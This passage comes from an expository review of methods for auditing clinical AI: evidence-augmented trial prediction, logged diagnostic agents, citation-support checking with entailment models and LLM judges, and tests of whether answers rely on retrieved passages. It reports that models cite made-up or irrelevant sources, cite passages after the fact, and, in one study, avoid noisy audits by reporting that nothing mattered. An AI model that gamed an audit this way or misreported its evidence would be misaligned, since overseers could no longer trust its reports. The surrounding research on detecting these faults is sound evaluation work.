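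Shen then gives this evidence to a stronger language model. Each line of evidence lists a concept in the protocol, the outcome it accompanied in past trials and how strong the association was. In one case, the model first predicted that a study of rectal cancer would be completed, because observational studies usually are. After receiving evidence that included the line that cancer confirmation "clearly more often ended in terminate", the model correctly changed its prediction to early termination.

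The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes. Chance is 50. The language model is deepseek-v4-flash, and Shen tested it on 250 protocols per task. The last column shows the change from the unaided model's score when Shen reversed the direction of every line of evidence.

| Task | Language model alone | Additive model alone | Language model with evidence | Change with reversed evidence |
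|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 61.0 | 65.2 | 71.2 | −18.2 |
| Serious side effects | 66.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | −11.8 |
| Duration | 66.0 | 75.4 | 75.6 | −27.5 |
| Number of participants | 57.2 | 67.5 | 67.6 | −9.9 |
| Dropout | 52.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 | −3.4 |

The evidence improved accuracy by 9.6 to 12.0 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because for each task Shen reports the version of the method that worked best on the test protocols. A single version for all tasks gained 9.1 points on average. The intervals are also wide, from 0.7 to 23.6 points for dropout. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, improved from 62.9 to 70.8 on completion.

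Reversing the evidence lowered accuracy below the no-evidence level on every task, although the decrease on the dropout task was not statistically significant. This shows that the gain came from the content of the evidence and not from the extra prompting. Listing the concepts without their direction and strength didn't help either. The reversal also shows that deepseek-v4-flash will follow wrong evidence. GPT-5.6-terra was less affected. With reversed evidence, it scored 63.7 after revising its answers, about the same as without help, and 59.8 after a further step that selected among answers.

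Shen also tested the explanations by deleting the passages they cited. On the completion task, deleting the additive model's cited passages changed its predicted probability 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length. For the explanations that the two language models wrote for their own predictions, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.2. In 37% of cases, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability after its cited passages were deleted. On the task of predicting the number of participants, all three models had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9, so the additive model had no advantage. The additive model's passages always came word for word from the protocol, while 16% to 19% of the language models' quotations could not be found in it.

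Only the additive model's predictions can be explained exactly. When a language model reads the evidence and makes the prediction instead, no formula connects the concepts to its answer. The language model is six points more accurate for completion, so a user has to choose between that accuracy and a prediction that anyone can recompute. For duration and number of participants, the two models are almost equally accurate, so the additive model is the obvious choice for an audit.

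The evidence lines can also conflict with the additive model's weights. Each line gives the rate of an outcome among past trials with a concept, minus the overall rate, whereas the weights account for the other concepts. If trials that require cancer confirmation usually stop early because they recruit slowly, the evidence line will show a strong association between that requirement and stopping early, but the weight may be small if another concept already captures slow recruitment.

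### A diagnosis logged at every step

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that records the probability of every option at every step rather than computing a diagnosis as a sum. It runs fast enough for an auditor to change the evidence and try again.

The system uses a neural network to answer two kinds of question. For the first, the network divides probability among listed options, such as possible diagnoses or next actions. For the second, it estimates the probability that a statement is true, such as "this test should be ordered now". The system then follows fixed rules, taking the most probable action and ordering a test if the probability that it should be ordered is at least 0.5. It logs each question, the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule. Restricting the system to lists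 prevents it from ordering a test that doesn't exist, but also excludes any real option missing from the list.

One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgery to remove her gallbladder. From the history alone, the system gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though hers was already gone, and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs, which was the correct diagnosis. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. A doctor reviewing the case can see that the system started with an impossible diagnosis and can identify which result corrected it.

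These changes depend on the order in which results arrive, unlike the contributions in an additive model. If the chest scan had come first, it might have received credit for most of the rise from 0.05. To find out whether a diagnosis depends on a result, someone has to remove the result and rerun the system.

Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It gave the correct diagnosis in 86.5% of cases, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for agents built on three language models. It took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, while the agents took more than 90 seconds. More than half of the accuracy gap between Decision2Care and the two agents that scored higher came from gallbladder inflammation, which it often recorded as gallstones alone. All the systems did badly on pneumonia, which Decision2Care diagnosed correctly in 45.7% of cases.

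The researchers then removed one source of information at a time from the completed records and repeated the diagnosis.

| Information removed | Cases that had it | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 |
| Lipase and amylase, in pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 |

Lipase and amylase are enzymes that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. In the pancreatitis cases, removing any other source made no difference. This is good evidence that the system relies on the test a doctor would use. Across all diseases, removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The system may still use these sources, because another source may contain the same information, and removing one source at a time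 can't reveal such overlap.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether the system's confidence could show which diagnoses need a doctor's review. Confidence was at least 0.70 in 269 cases, and 265 of those diagnoses were correct. In each of the four errors, confidence had jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when a single imaging report arrived. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the system adopted that diagnosis.

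Removing the report corrected the diagnosis in three of the four cases. The exception was the pancreatitis case, where the system had never ordered the enzyme tests. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a doctor. Another of the four may not be a real error. The scan was taken the day after a gallbladder operation, and the system diagnosed the bleeding it showed, while the benchmark expected the inflammation that had led to the operation.

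The researchers knew which four cases to investigate because they had the recorded diagnoses. A hospital using the system on new patients would see 269 confident diagnoses with nothing to distinguish the four wrong ones. The log is therefore more useful for explaining a known error than for finding one. A hospital could still search its logs for cases where one report accounts for most of the confidence, and ask a doctor to reread those reports.

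Misleading evidence usually lowered the system's confidence. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal findings, accuracy fell to 22.2%, and only 4.2% of cases stayed above the confidence threshold. Of those, 84.3% were still correct. The confidence scores work for ranking cases, but Bao and colleagues note that a hospital would have to check the probabilities against real frequencies in its own patients.

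### When an association does not hold for this patient

Every method here learns from past cases, but an association among past patients may not apply to the next one. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients most similar to the 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation had a stroke, but the similarity measure ignored blood thinners. Of the 80 who took no blood thinner, 28 had a stroke (35%), and of the 20 who took one, 2 did (10%). If she already takes a blood thinner, 10% is probably a better estimate for her than 30%. An auditor who checked all 100 records and the arithmetic would find no mistake.

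The difference between 35% and 10% also doesn't show what the drug would do for her. Doctors may have avoided prescribing it to the frailest patients, who were more likely to have a stroke anyway. To learn the drug's effect, she needs evidence from a trial that assigned it at random, or from a study that accounted for such differences between patients.

The recorded outcomes can also mislead. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, a patient counts as having no kidney problem if nobody measured kidney function or if the stay ended before the problem appeared. Patients whose doctors order more tests will therefore seem to have more problems. A short time on a ventilator can look like a good outcome even when it was short because the patient died. *Literature-Augmented Clinical Outcome Prediction* can count a study of patients with cirrhosis, a severe liver disease, as evidence against a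 long time on a ventilator because many of those patients died early.

Doctors' decisions can create an association too. Decision2Care also predicts deaths, and Bao and colleagues warn that its estimates may partly reflect early decisions to limit treatment if the record includes those decisions. A patient whose doctors have stopped active treatment is more likely to die, so the prediction may be accurate, but it would be a poor reason to stop treating someone else.

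Shen likewise describes the weights in SAE-Audit as associations, not causes. If the sponsor of the rectal cancer study deleted the requirement for laboratory confirmation from its protocol, the predicted chance of completion might rise. But the trial would be no easier to run, and it might enrol people who don't have cancer.

An association can still give good forecasts when new patients resemble the old ones and receive similar care, but the reader has to check whether this patient differs in a way that matters. In most patients whose notes mention abdominal pain and an inflamed gallbladder, it is reasonable to suspect the gallbladder, but the notes for the woman with the clot in her lungs also recorded that surgeons had removed hers.

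## Checking that the evidence supports each claim

In the study of scored snippets by McInerney and colleagues, clinicians rated three invented snippets as useful. An organisation therefore can't rely on readers to notice when a passage doesn't establish the claim beside it. It needs to check support systematically, and the usual method tests an answer one claim at a time:

1. Split the answer into claims.
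2. Check that each claim has a citation.
3. Check that the quoted text exists in the source.
4. Judge whether that text, read by itself, establishes every part of the claim.

Software can look up citations and quotes exactly. Splitting an answer into claims and judging whether the evidence supports each one require interpretation, and the auditor's choices in these steps change the results.

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Verifiable by Construction* follows this procedure from start to finish, treat each sentence as one claim. They use a language model to discard sentences that make no checkable clinical statement. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a finer split, with one fact per claim. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The drug halved the number of strokes and caused no extra bleeding", and the cited passage covers only the strokes. Counted by sentence, none of the answer has full support,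 but counted by fact, half of it does. For an answer with *n* claims, MedRAGChecker then reports two figures:

faithfulness = (claims that the evidence entails) / *n*

hallucination rate = (claims that the evidence contradicts) / *n*

A claim that the evidence neither entails nor contradicts doesn't count toward either figure, so an answer with no supporting evidence can have a hallucination rate of zero.

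To measure coverage, the auditor has to decide which claims each citation belongs to. Zhang and colleagues credit each citation to the nearest claim before it. The small model gpt-4.1-mini tends to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6% of its claims were counted as having a citation. If each citation could cover up to five preceding claims, the figure would be 86.3%, but readers would have to work out which quote belonged to which claim.

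Checking only that a source exists is not enough, especially when a model cites from parametric memory. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which models had to give a PubMed number for every clinical claim. Of the 577 different numbers Claude Opus 4.6 produced, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and only 15.3% were clinically relevant. A doctor who looked up one of these numbers would find a real paper and might not notice that it was about another disease.

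In the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave the question, the claim and its quotes to an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade. The judge chose one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. In one case, claude-opus-5 had written that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from week 12 of pregnancy, to lower her risk of preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote was genuine and gave the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week, and the judge rated the claim "partially supported".

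### How fourteen models performed

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on questions about four American guidelines on preventing heart disease and managing blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote the 222 questions, each based on a particular section. For each question, all the models received the same retrieved sections, which included the section it was based on about 92% of the time. This makes the test easier than clinical work, where the guidelines may not contain the answer.

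The table gives results for eight of the models. Each percentage is a share of that model's claims, and the last column also counts claims that better quotes from the same sections could have supported.

| Model | Claims | With a citation | With a genuine quote | Fully supported | Fully supported with better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
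| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| glm-4.7-flash | 631 | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The three lowest-ranked models are all small, and many of their claims never reached the judge because they lacked citations or misquoted the guidelines. Only 69.0% of claude-haiku-4.5's quotes were genuine. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since gpt-5-mini, which is also small, had the highest share of fully supported claims.

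The larger models almost always quoted accurately. Most of their failures came at the last step, when the judge checked whether the quote supported the claim. Of claude-opus-5's 658 claims, 645 had a genuine quote. The judge rated 244 of these as fully supported, 399 as partially supported, two as unsupported and none as contradicted.

Partial support is common mainly because models add details that their quotes don't contain, like the starting week for aspirin. Added details accounted for 347 of the 401 quoted claims by claude-opus-5 that lacked full support. Another 40 stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, nine extended it to more patients, and five presented an association as a cause. These distortions may be more dangerous than added details, because the quote covers the same topic and a reader can easily miss the difference between "may" and "should".

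Quotes fully supported 38% of claude-opus-5's quoted claims, compared with 77% of gpt-5.4's, and claim length explains only a small part of this gap. Long claims contain more details to support, and more than half of claude-opus-5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. But even for claims under 25 words, claude-opus-5's quotes gave full support 59.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for gpt-5.4. If claude-opus-5 had written claims of the same lengths as gpt-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, about 45% of its quoted claims would have had full support.

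The instruction to give a short quote also affected the scores. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quote that supports every point of the claim, claude-opus-5's score rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and gpt-5.4's from 75.6% to 88.2%. The quotes became about 27% longer on average. Repeating the original test twice gave claude-opus-5 scores of 43.4% and 43.2%, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

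Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model each claim with an unsupported detail and asked it to copy text from those sections that supported the detail. It found such text for 316 of claude-opus-5's claims, which would raise the share with full support to 85.1%. Software confirmed that the text was genuine, but no second judge checked that it completed the support, so this figure may be slightly too high. Most of these cases are what Buchmann and Gurevych call citation failures, and an auditor should look for a better quote before rejecting the claim.

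### Entailment models as checkers

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and outputs the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train it on pairs of texts that people have labelled. It is much smaller than a general-purpose language model, so it can check thousands of citations with little compute.

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four language models answer 500 biomedical questions with citations to PubMed abstracts, then used an entailment model to check whether each citation supported its sentence. When the language models received three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of the citations did. Retrieving more abstracts lowered this share. Supplying the reference documents for each question improved the answers but hardly changed the quality of the citations, which suggests that much of the problem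 lies in how models cite rather than in retrieval.

That conclusion fits the results from the guideline test, but a checker that rejects good citations would also give a low share, whichever documents the models received. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fuhsman, 2026) compared several checkers with human labels on citations to PubMed abstracts. Three checkers based on entailment had 70% to 78% precision but only 34% to 60% recall, which suggests that they miss much of the support that people recognise. Llama-3.3, a general-purpose language model, scored about 77% on both. The true share of supporting citations in VERICITE may therefore be higher than the reported 27% to 41%.

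Entailment scores can also miss unsupported claims. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. An entailment model scored every sentence against the trial record, and each summary's score was the average of its sentence scores. One person graded 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of accuracy. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, with an average grade of 1.55. Summaries with higher entailment scores tended to get better grades overall (a correlation of 0.304), but the scores had no detectable relation to the grade for unsupported claims (−0.058).

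Williams's explanation is that an invented but plausible statement doesn't contradict the trial record, so it can still receive a normal entailment score. A good entailment model should classify such a statement as neither entailed nor contradicted, so this would be a fault of the particular model rather than of entailment scoring itself. Averaging may also contribute, since a summary with seven sentences that score 0.9 and one invented sentence that scores 0 still averages 0.79. With only 51 summaries and one grader, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to +0.22, so there could be a weak relation but not a useful one. Williams also reports that adding retrieved abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment score by 0.0125, a statistically significant gain, but this doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

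A checker that works well on one kind of answer may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* compares eight automatic checkers with human labels using AUROC, the probability that a checker scores a supported claim higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows three of them: a general entailment model; MiniCheck, a model trained specifically to check claims against documents; and BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are.

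| Test set | Entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LFQA, long answers and long passages | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| HAGRID, long answers and short quotes | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA and no better than guessing on LFQA. It did well on HAGRID, so long answers alone don't cause the failure. Long passages might cause it, but the study could not establish this. Performance on other test sets is also a poor guide to choosing a checker. When the researchers picked the checker with the best average on three test sets and applied it to a fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 lower than that of the best checker for that set. A hospital therefore has to test any checker on a sample of the hospital's own answers that people have labelled.

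### LLM judges

An LLM judge can follow a written definition of support, consider several quotes together and explain its verdict. Researchers often measure its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge and the first annotator agreed on 64 of them, or 91.4%. The agreement expected by chance was 39.6%, so κ = (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) ≈ 0.86. κ was 0.81 between the judge and the second annotator, and 0.85 between the two annotators.

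The few disagreements were mostly cases in which the judge was stricter. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported, but they also found full support for four or five of the 30 that it had called partially supported. An auditor can use such a sample to correct the judge's totals:

corrected share = Σ (share of claims with verdict *v*) × (fraction of those that people call fully supported)

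For claude-opus-5, this raises the figure from 0.371 to about 0.46 (0.371 × 1 + 0.606 × 0.15). The correction is rough because the 70 claims came from all 14 models and 30 partial verdicts are too few to estimate the fraction precisely.

The share of claims rated as fully supported can vary considerably with the judge model. For gemini-3.8-flash's quoted claims, it was 73.5% with deepseek-v4-flash (the main judge), 67.6% with gpt-5-mini and 53.6% with grok-4.3. But gpt-5.4 scored far above claude-opus-5 with all three judges. Comparisons between systems may therefore be more reliable than a single system's percentage, provided the same judge grades all of them.

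Agreement between LLM judges doesn't show that they are right. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 items and agreed much more with each other (κ of 0.83) than with people (about 0.47). Opus scored claims on four test sets with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.92, so it never dropped to chance as the entailment model did. But it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic checkers and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

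*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) classifies the errors that six language models made when they checked medical answers against retrieved passages. The models rarely invented evidence (at least 97% of their explanations relied only on the passages). More often, they drew the wrong conclusion from real text. In 6.4% to 22.1% of cases, depending on the model, they took evidence to refute a claim that it didn't contradict. They misread clinical terms in 1.4% to 16.0% of cases and failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 2.5% to 10.3%. An auditor who reads such explanations should therefore check the reasoning as well as the quotations.

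### Human graders

Human graders read the claim and the passage and choose a verdict, usually following written guidelines. Researchers measure the other checkers against the human graders' labels, but people also make mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human graders with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems to 36 topics. The human graders and GPT-4o disagreed mostly about partial support. Some human graders had not read the passage carefully and chose "no support" when it fully supported the sentence. Occasionally they chose "full support" for a passage with no relevant information.

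A second human grader then reassessed the cases where the first grader and GPT-4o disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first grader. A κ of 0.47 between a judge and human labels may therefore reflect errors by both the judge and the human labelers. It would be useful to have a second person review the disagreements before changing the judge or discarding the labels.

Partial support is also hard to judge because graders can reasonably disagree about how much a reader may infer from a passage, such as by doing the subtraction needed to find George Harrison's age. Graders need a rule for such cases before they start, and enough clinical knowledge to recognise which missing details matter.

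### True evidence about the wrong drug

A passage can match every detail of a claim and still be about a different subject. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied answers that present evidence about one drug as if it were about another. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X, and the system answers, "In a trial of 4,000 patients, the treatment reduced strokes by 21%." The passage it quotes as evidence gives the same figures but comes from a trial of drug Y. If neither the answer nor the quote names the drug, a checker that compares only the two will find full support.

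Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on cases built to provoke this error. Under the hardest conditions, the models made it 8% to 87% of the time. Even models trained on medical or biomedical text had rates as high as 86.7%. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the error disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead. In a working system, the error rate was 7.8% across 740 pairs of drugs and diseases, and 13.6% for recently approved drugs.

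The remedy is a separate check that the evidence concerns the drug in the question. The version Caruzzo and colleagues tested found 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real errors. That second figure would probably be lower in a system that made the error less often. The check needs the source's title or surrounding text, because a short quote may not identify the drug. It also helps to require, as Rashkin and colleagues do, that a sentence make sense on its own. Once "the treatment" becomes "drug X", a passage about drug Y no longer supports the claim.

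Patient records can cause the same confusion between people. If a note reads "Father had a stroke at 60", a system could accurately quote "had a stroke at 60" as evidence that the patient herself had a stroke.

### Accurate answers that mislead

An answer can leave a false impression even when every claim in it is true and fully supported. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, tested this with 178 health queries on Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. They used GPT-4o to label the answers and spot-checked its labels.

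Thirteen of the conditions they searched for are diagnoses that many doctors dispute. Every answer mentioned the dispute when the query was just the condition's name, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the query asked for its symptoms. An answer that lists the symptoms accurately but omits the dispute would pass a support check, yet a patient may conclude from it that the diagnosis is well established.

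Wong and colleagues also asked about complications of 28 medical procedures. Google's answers included statistics on how often complications occur for 4% of these queries, and Perplexity's did for 5%. Google's answers mentioned the benefits of the procedure for 6% of the queries, and Perplexity's did for 10%. A patient who reads a list of real complications without their rates can easily overestimate the danger.

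The wording of a question also changed which sources the products used. The researchers asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the pages cited in the two answers, using the same overlap measure that Jeon and colleagues applied to patients. The average overlap was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, so most pages appeared in only one of the two answers. Even when both answers cited the same page, they drew on different parts of it.

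Taking a statement out of context can have a similar effect. One answer about removing both breasts to treat cancer said that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to stop the cancer returning. This was true, but the answer left out the cited source's point that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in patients with certain genetic mutations. Without that context, the statement sounds like a reason to have the operation.

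These products have changed since the study, so the percentages may no longer apply. But checking claims one at a time still can't reveal what an answer leaves out. An auditor can reverse the wording of the question and compare the answers, or read the whole source and judge whether it would give a patient the same impression as the answer.

Showing readers the passages that contradict an answer also helps. *eTracer* (2026) describes a tool that marks both supporting and contradicting evidence for each sentence. In a study, 30 people found 51.9% of the contradictions with this tool and 27.9% with only document-level citations. When the tool showed only supporting evidence, they found 23.4%, which was no better than with document-level citations. Showing contradicting passages would not reveal a missing complication rate, however, because the list of complications doesn't conflict with anything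 in the source.

### Claims that no single passage can support

Some claims combine several sources. Suppose an answer says that two trials of a drug found fewer strokes, but that only one of them included patients over 75. Each trial report supports only part of this sentence, so a checker that tests one citation at a time could reject both, even though together they establish the claim. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the judge all the quotes for a claim at once. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* tested how well an entailment model could find the source passages for sentences that often combined several. The model's first choice was correct 58.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for simple word overlap.

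A broader claim, such as "most trials found a benefit", also requires a count. The reader needs a list of the trials, the result of each and the rule for including them. An auditor can then check each result against its report and redo the count. Three genuine quotes from trials that found a benefit don't show that most trials did if the reader doesn't know how many other trials there were.

A claim that something is absent may have no passage to cite. "She has no recorded history of serious bleeding" is a statement about the whole record, but a note that reads "no history of bleeding" shows only what one doctor wrote on one day. Without such a note, the evidence consists of what the system searched for, which documents it searched, the date of the search, and how often such a search finds a bleed when there is one.

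Suppose 10% of similar patients have a serious bleed in their records, and the search finds 90% of these without ever reporting one that isn't there. If it finds nothing for this patient, the probability that her record contains a bleed is

0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If the search finds only half of the bleeds, the probability is about 5.3%. Neither figure accounts for bleeds that nobody recorded. Auditors can also overlook claims of absence when they split up an answer. The filter in *Verifiable by Construction* discards statements saying that the system found no relevant guidance, so wrongly giving this reply would not lower a model's final percentages.

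A forecast, such as a 30% risk of stroke, goes beyond the facts that passages can support. Suppose a system cites a guideline table that gives a 20% risk for patients like the 78-year-old, and a kidney test as the reason for going higher. If no source quantifies how much kidney disease raises the risk, the extra ten points are the system's own estimate. A judge with only four verdicts would probably call the whole forecast "partially supported", the same label it gives to a claim with an incomplete quote. The auditor needs a separate label for estimates, because better quotes can fix an incomplete citation but can't supply the missing support for this forecast.

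## Testing whether the prediction depended on the evidence

A passage can support a claim that the model wrote from parametric memory. To test whether the claim depended on the passage, an auditor therefore has to change the input or the model's internal state and observe how the output changes. The tests below are ordered from least to most access required to the system.

| Test | Access needed | What the tester looks for |
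|---|---|---|
| Remove a passage | Control over the passages the model receives | Whether the answer changes |
| Alter a fact in the passages | The same | Which version of the fact the answer gives |
| Plant a phrase in another passage | The same | Whether the citation moves |
| Remove many random sets of passages | Also the probability that the model assigns to a given answer | How much each passage raises that probability |
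| Trace internal activations | The model's weights | Which parts of the network affect the output |

A hospital that runs its own retrieval system can do the first three tests, but a customer of a closed product often can't, because the vendor decides which passages reach the model.

### Removing a passage

The simplest test is to delete the cited passage, ask again and compare the answers. Bao and colleagues did this with scan reports, and Shen did it with passages from trial protocols. For the 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation, the tester would delete the cardiology note. But an old letter may also mention the diagnosis, so an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that the system didn't use the note.

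A single rerun gives only a yes or no. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define the influence of one part of the input, such as a paragraph, as the probability that replacing it changes the answer:

Δⱼ = P( M(*x* with part *j* replaced) ≠ M(*x*) )

Here M(*x*) is the model's answer to the original input. The tester estimates the part's influence by replacing it several times with different text and counting how often the answer changes. If the true influence is 0.5, the typical error is about 0.29 with the paper's default of three replacements and 0.09 with 30. Replacing one part at a time also misses overlaps like the one between the cardiology note and the letter. Testing every combination of ten passages would take 1,024 runs.

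An answer can also change because a passage is present, even if the model doesn't use that passage as evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier research in which models disregarded an answer they knew in more than 60% of cases when a passage, even an irrelevant one, preceded the question. Comparing the change with the one caused by deleting a random passage, as Shen did, partly addresses this problem.

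The tester also has to decide which passages to remove. Zhang and colleagues show that checking only the passages a model names as important gives it a reason to name fewer. If developers score the model on how closely its reports match the measured influence of the passages, each check carries some risk of a penalty because the measurement is noisy, and the model can avoid checks by reporting that nothing mattered. When the researchers explained such incentives to commercial language models, whether the models reported honestly or stayed silent depended almost entirely on the audit rule. Checking some passages regardless of what the model reports removes the incentive to stay silent. For cited answers, that means also removing a few uncited passages.

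### Altering what a passage says

Changing a fact in the retrieved passages, unlike deleting it, makes the passages conflict with the model's original answer. Abbas and colleagues take a value from that answer, usually a year, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, they attribute the answer to memory.

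When altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". When altered passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, the same model repeated its earlier answer, 1037, and cited two of those passages as support.

Abbas and colleagues tested six open models on 800 questions each. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers from memory rose with size, from 1.2% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%, about twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. These rates depend heavily on how far the false year is from the true one.

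| Distance of the false year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Retrieval was the same in every row, so the differences reflect how readily the models accept the false date. It is reasonable for a model to reject a passage that places the Seljuks in 1866, and a model that does so may well have relied on the passages when they were correct. The smallest change is therefore the best guide to ordinary behaviour. The prompt also matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 5.4% of cases when the prompt contained no worked examples and in 12.6% when it contained four.

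Incomplete edits can also inflate the measured rate of answers from memory. In the first version of their test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. They counted an answer of 2016 as memory, though the model might have read it in the title. Correcting the titles, and dropping cases where the question itself contained the value, reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. A hospital that tests a model by altering a dose in a guideline would have to change it in every table, heading and summary the model receives.

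The researchers also used entailment models to try to identify which answers came from memory, but the models did no better than chance. They argue that support checks must fail here because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would fail for this reason. But it can't explain this result, because after the edit, none of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for remembered values contained those values. A good support checker should have detected that the years differed, yet the one they used gave the remembered claims higher average scores than the others, which suggests that the checkers were weak.

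### Planting a phrase in another passage

The third test changes only a passage the model didn't cite. If the model cites the passage it used, adding a few irrelevant words to another passage shouldn't change the citation.

Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. From each answer they took a short phrase that had a citation, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and ran the model again. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages that the search had returned but the first answer hadn't cited, and 55% for passages that the first answer had cited for something else. They concluded that post-rationalization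 is common.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan reproduced the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

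Their main addition is a control. A model might cite the altered passage even without the phrase, so they subtract the rate at which it does:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | no phrase)

The table shows their results for Natural Questions. "Same claim" counts a citation only if it is attached to the sentence the phrase came from, and "anywhere" counts one anywhere in the answer.

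| Passage that received the phrase | Citation counted | With the phrase | Without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | Same claim | 52/371 (14.0%) | 0/371 | +14.0 |
| Taken from another question | Same claim | 40/371 (10.8%) | 0/371 | +10.8 |
| Cited for a different sentence | Anywhere | 58/69 (84.1%) | 69/69 (100%) | −15.9 |
| Cited for a different sentence | Same claim | 9/69 (13.0%) | 0/69 | +13.0 |

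The control in the first row has to be zero. Without the phrase, the input is the same as the original, and the model ran without randomness, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for this claim. The researchers had chosen the passage for that reason. All 14.0 points are therefore due to the four added words.

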